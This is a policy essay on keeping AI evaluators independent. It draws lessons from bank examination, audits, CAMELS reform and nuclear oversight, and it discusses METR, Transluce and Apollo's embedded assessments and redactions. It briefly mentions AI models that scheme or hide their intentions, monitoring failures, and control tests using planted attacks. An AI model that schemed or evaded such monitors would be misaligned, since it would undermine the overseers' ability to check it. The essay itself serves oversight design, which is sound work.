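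When a rule determines the answer, an outsider can catch a lenient examiner by checking the figures. Discretion removes that check, and a small bias can go unnoticed for years. Suppose examiners are 0.1 grades too lenient on average, and their ratings otherwise vary around the correct grade with a standard deviation of 0.5. Even someone who knew every correct grade would need about 200 ratings to detect the bias reliably, which would take ten years at 20 ratings a year.

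### Payment

When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor can lose the next contract by reporting bad news, so the company never has to ask for leniency. If companies keep hiring auditors who gave them good reports, lenient auditors will come to dominate the market even if no auditor ever changes an opinion.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report an experiment on auditor independence in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept choosing and paying its own auditors. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had engineers repeat some of the measurements.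 In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the plants they audited cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. Audit firms that worked under both systems also reported more truthfully under the new one, so they could evidently measure pollution accurately but often misreported it when the plant was paying.

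The researchers changed payment, assignment and checking at the same time, so the experiment cannot show how much payment alone mattered. It also relied on repeat measurements, and nobody can check a judgment that a model's risk is "very low" by repeating a measurement.

AI evaluators have done more about payment than about most other threats to their independence. METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. It reported in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it has little need for their money. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the nonprofit nor its staff will accept payment for the work, though OpenAI covers the cost of computing. For METR's autumn study of research acceleration, Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR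 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Free computing is still a benefit, but it is much less tempting than a fee because evaluators can use it for little besides the evaluation.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is also assessing OpenAI's. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this makes the arrangement look like contract work. Mowshowitz also cites a news report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Turning down that much money is good evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But its owners could still receive another offer, and the prospect of a sale that large would matter far more to them than any audit fee.

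### Control of access

Bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, but AI evaluators usually need an invitation from the company, which can decide what they see and whether to invite them again. Anthropic says that companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but this pledge leaves each company free to choose them.

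The best evidence that this affects judgment is METR's own account of the four-company pilot it published in May 2026. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had influenced the design of the exercise and smaller decisions along the way. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

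A careful evaluator should leave out weak claims, but this biases the report if the evaluator holds flattering claims to a lower standard. Readers can't check whether that happened. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report doesn't note other supporting details that companies removed. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

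Because companies could leave the pilot silently, a reader cannot tell whether a fifth company joined and then withdrew. If companies with worrying results are more likely to leave, a report on the remaining companies will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in the report is accurate.

The terms have changed considerably within a year.

| | METR's review of Anthropic's report (May 2026) | METR's four-company pilot (May 2026) | METR inside Anthropic (autumn 2026) | Transluce inside OpenAI (from December 2026) |
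|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The report, private documents and answers to questions | The strongest internal models and private information about their use | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Pay from the developer | None | None | None, but free tokens | None, but free computing, devices and workspace |
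| Publication | Anthropic could redact or veto | No veto, but companies could redact | No veto, but Anthropic could redact | No veto, but OpenAI can request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Ending the work | Anthropic could block the review, though METR could say it was under way | Companies could leave silently | Access remains voluntary | Six weeks, with later access still to be settled |

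The veto in the first column came from a nondisclosure agreement. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains that Anthropic checked the text before publication, mainly to remove sensitive information, and had a general power to block it. Anthropic made no redactions. It let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared. This made the veto much less useful for hiding bad news, but METR still wrote knowing that Anthropic could block publication.

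By October, Anthropic had given up the veto over METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can still require some redactions (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*). Anthropic describes the redactions as narrow, but in the November assessment METR described a right to redact any non-public information, which Anthropic used on most of the key evidence.

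Readers could trust such redactions more if evaluators judged them. METR did this in March, when it read Anthropic's unredacted sabotage report and assessed the redactions on four criteria, including their scope and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons (METR, 2026). It did not do the same in May for the private evidence that Anthropic had left out of its report. Evaluators can also list the kinds of material a company removed. METR employee Lucas Sato did this for METR's GPT-5 evaluation, where the missing material included longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of OpenAI's assurances. Sato said the redactions had not affected METR's conclusions or tone.

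### OpenAI's terms and the dispute with Apollo

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff need OpenAI's approval to take part, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

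These restrictions most affect what evaluators can learn from employees. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they talk substantively. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She argued that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

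Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also cannot publish something it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would prevent Apollo from presenting office gossip as fact, but an employee's account may be the only evidence that the company ignored a warning. If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

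Employees also need to feel safe enough to talk. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's recent firings expose the risks of self-policing. Whatever the reasons for those firings, employees who fear for their jobs will probably say less to an evaluator, especially if the company has to approve the conversation.

The Apollo pilot, in which six people would work inside OpenAI for four months, led to a dispute over access within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's full scope as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen of OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access and objected to Apollo's "attempt to influence decision making" during the discussions. Nightingale's researchers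 thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, as EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) also reported.

Outsiders cannot tell which account of the negotiations is right, but the dispute shows how control of access puts pressure on an evaluator. Apollo's complaint annoyed OpenAI while OpenAI was still deciding what Apollo could see. Apollo complained anyway, which is evidence against the simplest version of capture. The terms described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) allowed it to, because OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

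Transluce has a similar protection. It can ask for more access during its six weeks, and it will report which requests OpenAI approved and declined. It also hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, but the two organisations have not finalised the terms. A harsh first report could put the return at risk, and nobody outside would know if Transluce softened a sentence to protect it.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction, because OpenAI's staff may use a model heavily long before the company releases it, if it ever does. Transluce can still report these results privately, as part of its complete findings, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That gives someone above the company's executives a chance to act, but the public will not see these results.

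SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR cannot be one, partly because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges is right about METR's formal power, but throwing METR out after a critical report would embarrass Anthropic, so METR has some protection as long as the public is paying attention. It would have less protection if Anthropic answered questions more slowly or found reasons not to repeat the exercise.

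### Hope of later employment

Examiners often know that the companies they inspect could offer them better-paid jobs. They might go easy on a future employer, but they might also be strict to show how much they know. A company that faces demanding regulators has good reason to hire someone who understands them.

For *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), Lucca, Seru and Trebbi traced the careers of tens of thousands of US bank regulators through public CVs and compared their job moves with enforcement in each state. More regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what we would expect if banks mainly rewarded leniency. The researchers think this fits "regulatory schooling", in which regulators gain valuable expertise and may benefit from making rules complex.

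These findings count against a general exchange of leniency for jobs, but they cannot rule it out in individual cases. A regulator could be strict with nine banks and lenient with a tenth that is hiring, and state-level figures would hardly show it.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found in *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016) that credit rating analysts who left to work for companies they rated had inflated those companies' ratings before changing jobs. They had not inflated their ratings of other companies. The researchers detected this by comparing the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies on comparable scales. Similar bias among AI evaluators would be harder to detect this way, because they rarely judge the same developer on the same question.

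A small number of developers employ many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to judge them, so an evaluator may have few other places to work. The author notes in *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's AI law, show how quickly people move. Of the 18 writers and advisers listed in the report, one writer has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI. Two other writers are now at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and another is at a California state agency. These people were writing about policy rather than inspecting a company, and their moves are not evidence that anyone slanted the report.

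People also move from developers to evaluators. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee left to join METR. Former employees know where a developer is likely to have cut corners, which is hard to learn from outside. But they may also have friends at the company, share its view of which risks are serious, or hope to return. Banning equity removes a financial interest but does not address any of these problems.

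### Familiarity

An examiner who works beside a company's staff hears their explanations every day and learns which people are competent and decent. That knowledge is useful, but it can also make the examiner more reluctant to write that those people have managed something badly and more willing to accept their assurance that they will fix it.

The best-known account of examiners losing independence comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervised several of the largest US banks before the 2008 crisis. In 2009 its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. Beim interviewed staff and found a culture too deferential to banks. One employee reported seeing capture set in within three weeks of starting.

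But Beim also found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors. They worked towards consensus, which could weaken a finding before it reached the bank. To an outsider, this looks like capture by the bank, because both produce a mild report. The remedy would be different, since moving examiners to another bank would not help those who mainly feared their boss. Beim recommended hiring people willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

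The review is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. It relied on the recollections of people at one institution soon after a crisis, when many wanted to explain what had gone wrong, and it did not compare their ratings with those of more distant examiners. Beyhaghi and colleagues' study of bank holding companies suggests that being close can also help. On-site examiners departed further from what the figures predicted, as they would if they were learning something new.

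A later case at the New York Fed shows how hard capture is to prove. Carmen Segarra joined in 2011 and concluded that Goldman Sachs lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 for what it said was poor performance. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, some of which ProPublica and *This American Life* made public in 2014. A listener still has to decide whether Goldman's documents amounted to an adequate policy, which was the judgment in dispute.

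AI evaluators and developers are unusually close. METR discloses, in a passage that SE Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compares METR with accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. By that standard, METR might have to exclude some of its staff from work on Anthropic.

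Curi gives another example from METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. A spouse's prospective appointment can also affect an investigator's independence, but Curi reports no evidence that it did here.

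### Reliance on the company's expertise

An examiner with no personal ties to a company may still depend on its engineers to explain what the evidence means. The engineers built the monitor, know why a test failed and can usually offer a plausible innocent explanation. An honest examiner may accept that explanation because nobody else understands the system well enough to suggest another.

Bank regulation offers good evidence of this problem. International rules let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they need, if supervisors approve the models. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig compared the risks German banks reported under this system with how their loans performed. Banks systematically underreported risk, more so when they had more to gain. Supervisors had approved the models, but apparently could not tell when a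 bank was making its loans look safer than they were.

Loan defaults eventually exposed those banks' errors, but there may never be a comparable test of an AI developer's explanation for a monitoring failure. METR did catch one mistake during its 2025 review because someone there knew what to ask. METR's request for details led Anthropic to withdraw an assurance about its training.

Small teams depend more on the company to tell them where to look. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's autumn study used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. However well it used its time, a team that small could not have investigated every lead at a company of Anthropic's size.

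Evaluators could reduce this dependence by running their own tests. According to Mowshowitz, METR will set its own priorities, within an agreed scope, when it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce can also use some of its own tools. These arrangements let evaluators find evidence that the company does not already have an explanation for, but evaluators still cannot examine records the company never provides.

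### Political pressure and effective altruism

Government examiners can lose independence to politicians as well as companies. A politician who controls an agency's budget or appointments can make examiners reluctant to act, or have a strict examiner taken off the case.

In 1987 five US senators met federal regulators who were considering action against Lincoln Savings and Loan, a California lender. Charles Keating, the chairman of Lincoln's parent company, had raised money for all five. A new head of the regulatory agency later moved the case from the San Francisco examiners, who had wanted to seize Lincoln, to officials in Washington. Lincoln failed in 1989 and cost taxpayers about $3 billion. The senators said they were helping a constituent or making ordinary enquiries, and regulators disagreed among themselves about the evidence. Because judging whether a lender is unsafe takes discretion,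 officials could describe the transfer as a search for a fairer opinion.

Political pressure on AI evaluators is currently about who gets the work. Curi reports that the White House prefers the industry to police itself, and that some officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too closely tied to the leading developers. An organisation that wants official approval therefore has reason to please both the companies and the administration. A government examiner would not need a developer's invitation, but would be easier for politicians to pressure.

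The charge that evaluators have ties to effective altruism raises a different concern, that they will exaggerate catastrophic risk or neglect risks the movement cares less about. This bias would not reliably offset leniency towards developers, because an evaluator could be too worried about misaligned AI in general and still too trusting of a particular company whose staff share that worry.

METR replies that it takes no money from frontier developers. Curi also reports that AI companies and safety officials argue that the field has always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers are well suited to judging models. This is a good argument against requiring evaluators to have no connections at all, since evaluators without connections would often be less competent. But it doesn't show that evaluators with connections are unbiased. Refusing developers' money doesn't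 show that an evaluator is unbiased either, because donors can also have strong views about AI risk.

METR's record doesn't fit either charge neatly. It accepted Anthropic's early "very low" ratings, but in November it thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed a warning threshold. Still, a few verdicts on questions with no known answer can't rule out a moderate bias in either direction.

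### What the remedies cost

Rotation moves examiners before they grow too close to a company. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to change every five years. But the longer newcomers take to become useful, the more working time is lost. If an AI evaluator needs three months to learn a developer's systems, that would take up a quarter of a one-year assignment but only a twelfth of a three-year one. AI systems change so quickly that some of this knowledge would go out of date anyway, so short assignments would waste less of it than they would in banking. Replacing only part of the team at a time would preserve more of it.

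Central funding prevents a company from using money to reward a particular evaluator. A public body could charge all developers and pay evaluators from the common fund, much as the Gujarat researchers did. It would have to pay enough to compete with developers for staff, or the evaluators would become more independent but less able to challenge what engineers told them. Compulsory fees are not enough if companies can choose their examiner. The federal agency that supervises national banks gets most of its funding from their fees, and a bank can switch regulators by changing its charter.

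Random assignment stops companies from choosing lenient evaluators. If one of five qualified evaluators is lenient, a company that knows which one can choose it every time, but a random draw would select it only 20% of the time. However, evaluators specialise. Apollo studies scheming and SecureBio studies biological risks, so drawing from all evaluators could assign a biosecurity group to judge whether a model hides its intentions. Drawing only from specialists in the relevant risk avoids this, but for some risks there may be only one or two good candidates. Companies would also have to give every evaluator the same access, or they could punish a strict one by showing it fewer files.

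Waiting periods reduce the value of a future job offer. For one year after leaving their agency, senior US bank examiners are barred by law from working for a bank they recently examined, but they can still join one of thousands of others. A waiting period could exclude an AI evaluator who had examined all the leading developers from most of the well-paid jobs in the field, and some talented people would refuse the post. Those who accepted might disproportionately be people who would never work for a developer on principle, which would strengthen the complaint that evaluators share one outlook. A one-year ban limited to companies the evaluator had recently examined would deter fewer recruits, but a developer could still reward leniency with a job after the year ended.

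OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Disclosure preserves almost all the available expertise, because evaluators with useful backgrounds can keep working while readers learn about their connections. It works best for facts such as a former employer or a shareholding. Evaluators can't usefully disclose how much months of friendly meetings have made a company's explanation seem more convincing.

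Publishing requests for access, as Transluce plans to do, also would not reduce evaluators' expertise. It would let outsiders see whether a company repeatedly refused to provide the same kind of evidence, although an evaluator who had learned not to annoy the company might never ask for it.

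## Rules and procedures that limit discretion

Conflict-of-interest rules don't stop honest examiners from differing in how strict they are or how much weight they give a problem. To reduce these differences, an authority can write rules for how examiners turn evidence into a grade, or it can leave the grade to their judgment but control the procedure they follow to reach it.

### From free judgment to formula

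| Arrangement | What the examiner still decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Open rating | Everything, including which facts matter | Two examiners may be grading different things |
| Listed factors | The grade for each factor, and how much each one counts | Examiners can agree on every factor and still differ overall |
| Fixed weights | The grade for each factor | A fatal weakness in one area can vanish in the average |
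| Numerical triggers with a reasoned override | Whether a case is an exception, with written reasons | Examiners may override too freely, or not dare to |
| Pure formula | Nothing | The formula misses whatever it leaves out, and companies can aim at it |

METR's reviews of risk reports are close to open ratings, although METR does grade individual claims. CAMELS ratings are based on a list of factors. SaferAI's index uses fixed weights, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index is nearly a formula because it mostly adds up yes-or-no answers.

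A list of factors leaves more room for disagreement than it seems to. Suppose two examiners give a bank the same six component ratings. Real examiners don't write down weights, but these two act as if they used the ones below.

| Component | Rating from both examiners | Weight for examiner A | Weight for examiner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital adequacy | 2 | 10% | 25% |
| Asset quality | 2 | 15% | 25% |
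| Management | 4 | 45% | 15% |
| Earnings | 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Liquidity | 3 | 10% | 10% |
| Sensitivity to market risk | 2 | 10% | 10% |
| **Composite** | | **3.0** | **2.4, which rounds to 2** |

Examiner A finds the bank unsatisfactory and examiner B finds it fundamentally sound. More evidence would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the facts about the bank.

With fixed weights, the two examiners would reach the same composite. If management always counted for 30% and every other component for 14%, both would arrive at 2.74, which rounds to 3. But the same weights would give a bank with a 5 for liquidity and a 1 for everything else a composite of 1.56, which rounds to 2, even though the bank may be unable to pay its depositors next week. A numerical trigger can catch this case. For example, the authority could rule that a bank with a 5 on any component gets a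 composite of 4 or worse unless the examiner explains in writing why it deserves better.

If an authority records each time examiners override a rule, it can later check whether their exceptions predicted trouble better than the rule would have, and tighten or loosen the rule accordingly. Research on banking suggests that modest limits on discretion would make ratings slightly more accurate.

### The 2026 proposal to revise CAMELS

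In May 2026 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which sets common standards for US bank examiners, proposed the first major revision of CAMELS since 1996. The proposal, published in the Federal Register, would end the "special consideration" for management and restrict poor management ratings. Examiners could generally give management a 3 or worse for weak risk management only if the weakness resulted in "material financial risk" to the bank. They could still do so for unreliable financial reporting, failure to safeguard assets or significant breaches of the law.

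The council would also narrow what examiners look at. Examiners would no longer rate management on its depth and succession planning, or on how it responds to auditors and supervisors. At present they may consider unlisted factors. Under the proposal they could do this only in exceptional circumstances or because business practices had changed, and they would have to explain why in writing.

A and B might still disagree, because examiners could still weight the components differently. The threshold would affect their ratings more. If the bank's management problems did not amount to material financial risk, both examiners would normally have to rate management 2 or better. If both gave it a 2, both composites would be 2.1. The examiners would then agree, but only because the threshold kept them from counting a weakness they had both seen.

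Banks have two main complaints about the current management rating. *Shifting Sands in Supervision*, by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argues that a bank can get an unsatisfactory management rating for disobeying an examiner, however strong its finances. It also objects that the other five components already assess management, so one failing can count several times. The institute would abolish the management rating or replace it with a rating of operational risks and internal controls. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CAMELS Reform Arrives* (2026) points out that banks cannot publicly challenge their ratings, which makes vague standards harder on them.

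Tarullo partly agrees. He thinks examiners sometimes criticise minor matters to show their superiors that they are paying attention, or insist on a "best practice" when the bank's own method works just as well. But he calls the view that supervision should address only material financial risks "badly misguided".

Senators John Hickenlooper and Elizabeth Warren made the critics' case in an August letter (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). They argue that poor management shows up before poor figures do, and that it may be too late to act once a risk is material. Silicon Valley Bank went eight months in 2022 without a chief risk officer, the sort of problem an examiner would record under management depth and succession.

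The senators overreach when they infer from supervisors' "well-capitalized" ratings that the banks that failed in 2008 and 2023 showed no material financial risks. Those ratings cover capital, not liquidity or interest-rate risk. By the senators' own account, Silicon Valley Bank had been exceeding its limits on interest-rate risk since 2017 and had failed its own liquidity tests. An examiner could reasonably have called those risks material well before the bank collapsed. Whether the threshold would have prevented a warning depends on how "material" is defined.

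The council had not defined "material." Banking Dive reports that most of the roughly 80 comments on the proposal asked for more detail on the term, including some from banks that liked the general direction. The North Carolina Bankers Association warned that teams of examiners could apply it inconsistently. A rule meant to reduce differences between examiners could therefore create new ones, as disputes shift from how bad management is to whether its failings are material. State supervisors were divided. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (2026) supported the framework as long as examiners kept the discretion to raise all significant risks, while regulators in California and Illinois objected to weakening the management rating.

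The bank studies support giving management less weight in the composite, but they don't support ignoring a management problem until it threatens the bank's finances. The council acknowledged a small chance that its changes would make ratings less informative.

A change in definitions can also move ratings when the banks have not changed. After the Federal Reserve recently revised a similar system for large banks, about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed, a sharp increase from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). Some of those banks may have improved, but the two years' ratings are no longer comparable.

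On 4 December 2026 the council announced its final revisions and recommended that its member agencies adopt them. In general terms, FFIEC (2026) describes a final system that keeps the basic structure and focuses ratings on factors that materially affect a bank's condition. The recommendation does not bind examiners by itself. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, expects to issue its own proposal soon, and its examiners will use the existing system until it adopts a new one (Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026)). If the agencies adopt the revisions at different times, a rating of 3 could mean different things at different banks for a while.

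### How the nuclear regulator replaced its grades

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) went much further in 2000, when it replaced its plant ratings with a system built around numbers. It had graded reactors since the 1970s, at first with letters. The lowest grade was a C, which meant acceptable performance, and Three Mile Island had B's before its partial meltdown in 1979, according to *Reactor Oversight Process* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that often criticises the NRC.

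After the accident the NRC introduced the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance, or SALP. Every year or two, officials reviewed a plant's inspection record and gave it a 1, 2 or 3 in broad areas such as operations and maintenance. Plant owners complained that the grades depended on who was grading. A plant could also deteriorate for many months between reviews, and the reviews overlapped with two other assessment processes. In 1997 the commissioners told their staff to reconsider whether SALP and its numerical categories were worth having, and to address the use of engineering judgment (NRC (1997)). The NRC later conceded that its earlier methods had sometimes been redundant, inefficient and "overly subjective".

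Its replacement, the Reactor Oversight Process, uses performance indicators and inspection findings. Plants report the indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. Up to 3 shutdowns is green, more than 3 is white, more than 6 is yellow and more than 25 is red. Inspectors look for deficiencies, and for many of these, analysts estimate how much the deficiency raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. An increase of less than one in a million is green. Each tenfold step above that moves the finding to the next colour, so red begins at one in 10,000.

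Every quarter the NRC uses the colours to place each reactor in one of five columns of an "Action Matrix". Reactors with only green results get routine inspections, and those in later columns get more scrutiny. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards* describes this system as better than SALP but imperfect.

A good deal of judgment remains. Inspectors choose what to examine, and analysts choose the assumptions behind each risk estimate. Suppose a broken valve would add four in a million to the yearly chance of core damage if operators could do nothing about it. An analyst who assumes operators would recover 90% of the time gets 0.4 in a million, which is rated green, while one who assumes 50% gets 2 in a million, which is rated white. Senior officials can also depart from the matrix if they document their reasons, so the system is closer to a set of triggers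 that officials can override than to a pure formula.

The NRC's experience at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows the advantage of thresholds set in advance. When indicators and findings first pointed to a decline, the owner blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies. The matrix still triggered extra inspections, which found more problems, and the owner eventually replaced its senior managers. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011) calls this the process "at its best". An NRC official recalled in Nuclear Plant Journal (2019) that three white findings, the mildest grade above green, led to closer inspections at the Pilgrim plant in Massachusetts, which uncovered major problems.

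Indicators can miss serious problems, as they did at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. In early 2002, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin liner. The plant had looked like a good performer, but no indicator measured corrosion in that spot, and inspectors had not looked there closely enough.

Nobody can say how much safer the new system made reactors, because unplanned shutdowns and significant safety problems were already declining before the NRC introduced it, and no comparison group stayed on SALP. For 2024, the NRC (2025) placed 85 of 94 reactors in the best column and the other nine in the next one. That could mean the plants are well run or the thresholds are easy to meet.

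An AI authority could not copy the colour thresholds. Nuclear engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and valves fail, and models of how those failures combine to damage a core. Nobody has an equivalent for AI agents. But an authority could copy the rule that a minor finding automatically leads to closer inspection, because applying it doesn't require knowing the probability of a catastrophe. It could also keep its own risk models, as the NRC does, separate from those of the companies it inspects.

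### Procedures that keep the judgment

The simplest procedure is to have two examiners rate the same file without consulting each other. This measures their disagreement and, if the authority averages the ratings, reduces noise. If examiners discuss the file before rating it, they tend to move towards the view of whoever speaks first.

Suppose three examiners each have a typical error (standard deviation) of 0.5 grades. If they rate independently, their average has an error of about 0.29. If one of them speaks first and the other two move halfway towards that rating, the error of the average rises to about 0.35. The gap between the first speaker and each colleague also halves, so the panel looks more reliable even though its average is less accurate. Examiners should therefore write down their ratings before they discuss them, and the authority should keep the originals.

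Discussion is still valuable afterwards, and the best evidence for this comes from restaurant inspections. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, ran a randomised experiment with the health department for Seattle and King County, reported in *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017). For more than four months, half of the food-safety inspectors took part in peer review. Pairs visited an establishment together, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. They disagreed 60% of the time, even though they were looking at identical conditions. In weekly sessions, the group used these disagreements to identify confusing parts of the health code, and developed guidance and training on them.

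Ho then compared more than 28,000 inspections that inspectors in both groups had carried out alone. Peer review increased the violations they detected and scored by 17% to 19%, and it appeared to reduce the variation between inspectors. The county made peer review standard practice.

Because Ho assigned inspectors at random, peer review very probably caused the change. It is less clear that the inspections became more accurate. Inspectors may have found more violations because they missed fewer or because they became stricter, and the study did not test whether fewer diners fell ill. The inspectors also got joint visits, discussions and new guidance at the same time, so nobody can tell which mattered most. A health code already defines violations, whereas AI examiners would often have to work out what counts as one during the discussion.

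US bank supervisors have tried something comparable. After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve set up committees in which the teams supervising the largest banks discuss their findings with one another and with economists from elsewhere in the Fed. Tarullo thinks this encourages supervisors to raise half-formed worries, but some participants told him the programme had become rigid. The programme also needs more skilled staff than regulators could provide for thousands of smaller banks.

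Calibration on shared cases requires fewer resources. Examiners grade the same past files, compare their grades with a reference answer and learn why they differed. A 2012 review by Sylvia Roch and colleagues found that such training brings job performance ratings closer to those of experts by about half a standard deviation. The training works only if somebody has decided the reference answer. The psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers had practised together, but nobody had settled which standard they should apply.

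Anthropic's February 2026 risk report would make a good training case, because a trainee would have to ask about the individual answers to discover that the staff survey was miscounted.

In the statistician Roger Cooke's method of structured expert elicitation, experts give ranges for the quantity of interest and for other quantities whose true values the organisers know or will soon learn. Experts whose ranges for those other quantities are both accurate and narrow get more weight on the quantity of interest. Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2017 that this weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies when tested on questions not used to set the weights and scored on accuracy and precision combined. An AI authority could set weights using questions with known answers about monitoring failures or retested models, but skill at those questions may not carry over to questions about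 catastrophes.

None of these procedures makes an examiner look for a risk that nobody has thought of. Tarullo describes how supervisors' priorities can make this worse. Senior officials add the dangers they notice to a list, which over time becomes a checklist. An examiner who completes it is safe from criticism even if the bank later fails for a reason that isn't on the list, but one who skips an item to pursue a hunch takes a personal risk. A long list also leaves little time to pursue hunches.

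He suggests that AI could help, though he admits this is speculative. An agency would build its own model and give it financial data, confidential examination files and the bank's communications. The model would flag anomalies and possible weaknesses. With no career to protect, it would have no reason to omit unfashionable concerns. Human examiners would have to investigate each flag and record what they decided, and senior officials would have to record any decision to change or reject an examiner's conclusion.

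A written record of how supervisors respond to a model's warnings may matter more than the model itself. A Federal Reserve model had already pointed to a possible liquidity problem at Silicon Valley Bank, and nobody followed it up. Tarullo notes that agencies could start documenting such decisions now, without any new AI. When supervisors examine an AI developer, the model they use might come from that developer or share its models' blind spots. Using models from more than one developer would reduce this problem.

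### A rating sheet for an AI developer

Peer review and independent rating before discussion have the best support, and both are practical when there are only a few developers to assess. The hypothetical rating sheet below combines them with a few fixed rules. Supervisors grade each component from 1 to 5, as in CAMELS.

| Component | Fixed rule | Left to the examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | The examiner repeats some tests with outside tools | How close the models are to enabling serious harm |
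| Control of AI agents | The examiner, not the company, picks the planted attacks and the transcripts to read | Whether the attacks resemble real ones |
| Security of model weights | No grade better than 3 if access records are missing, unless the examiner gives written reasons | Whether a capable thief would succeed |
| Management and candour | The examiner grades the risk report before giving a view of the overall risk | Whether the company looks for bad news and passes it on |

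The components of the overall grade have no fixed weights, because nobody has the data to set them. But if the overall grade is more than one grade better than the worst component, the examiner must explain why and a senior official must agree.

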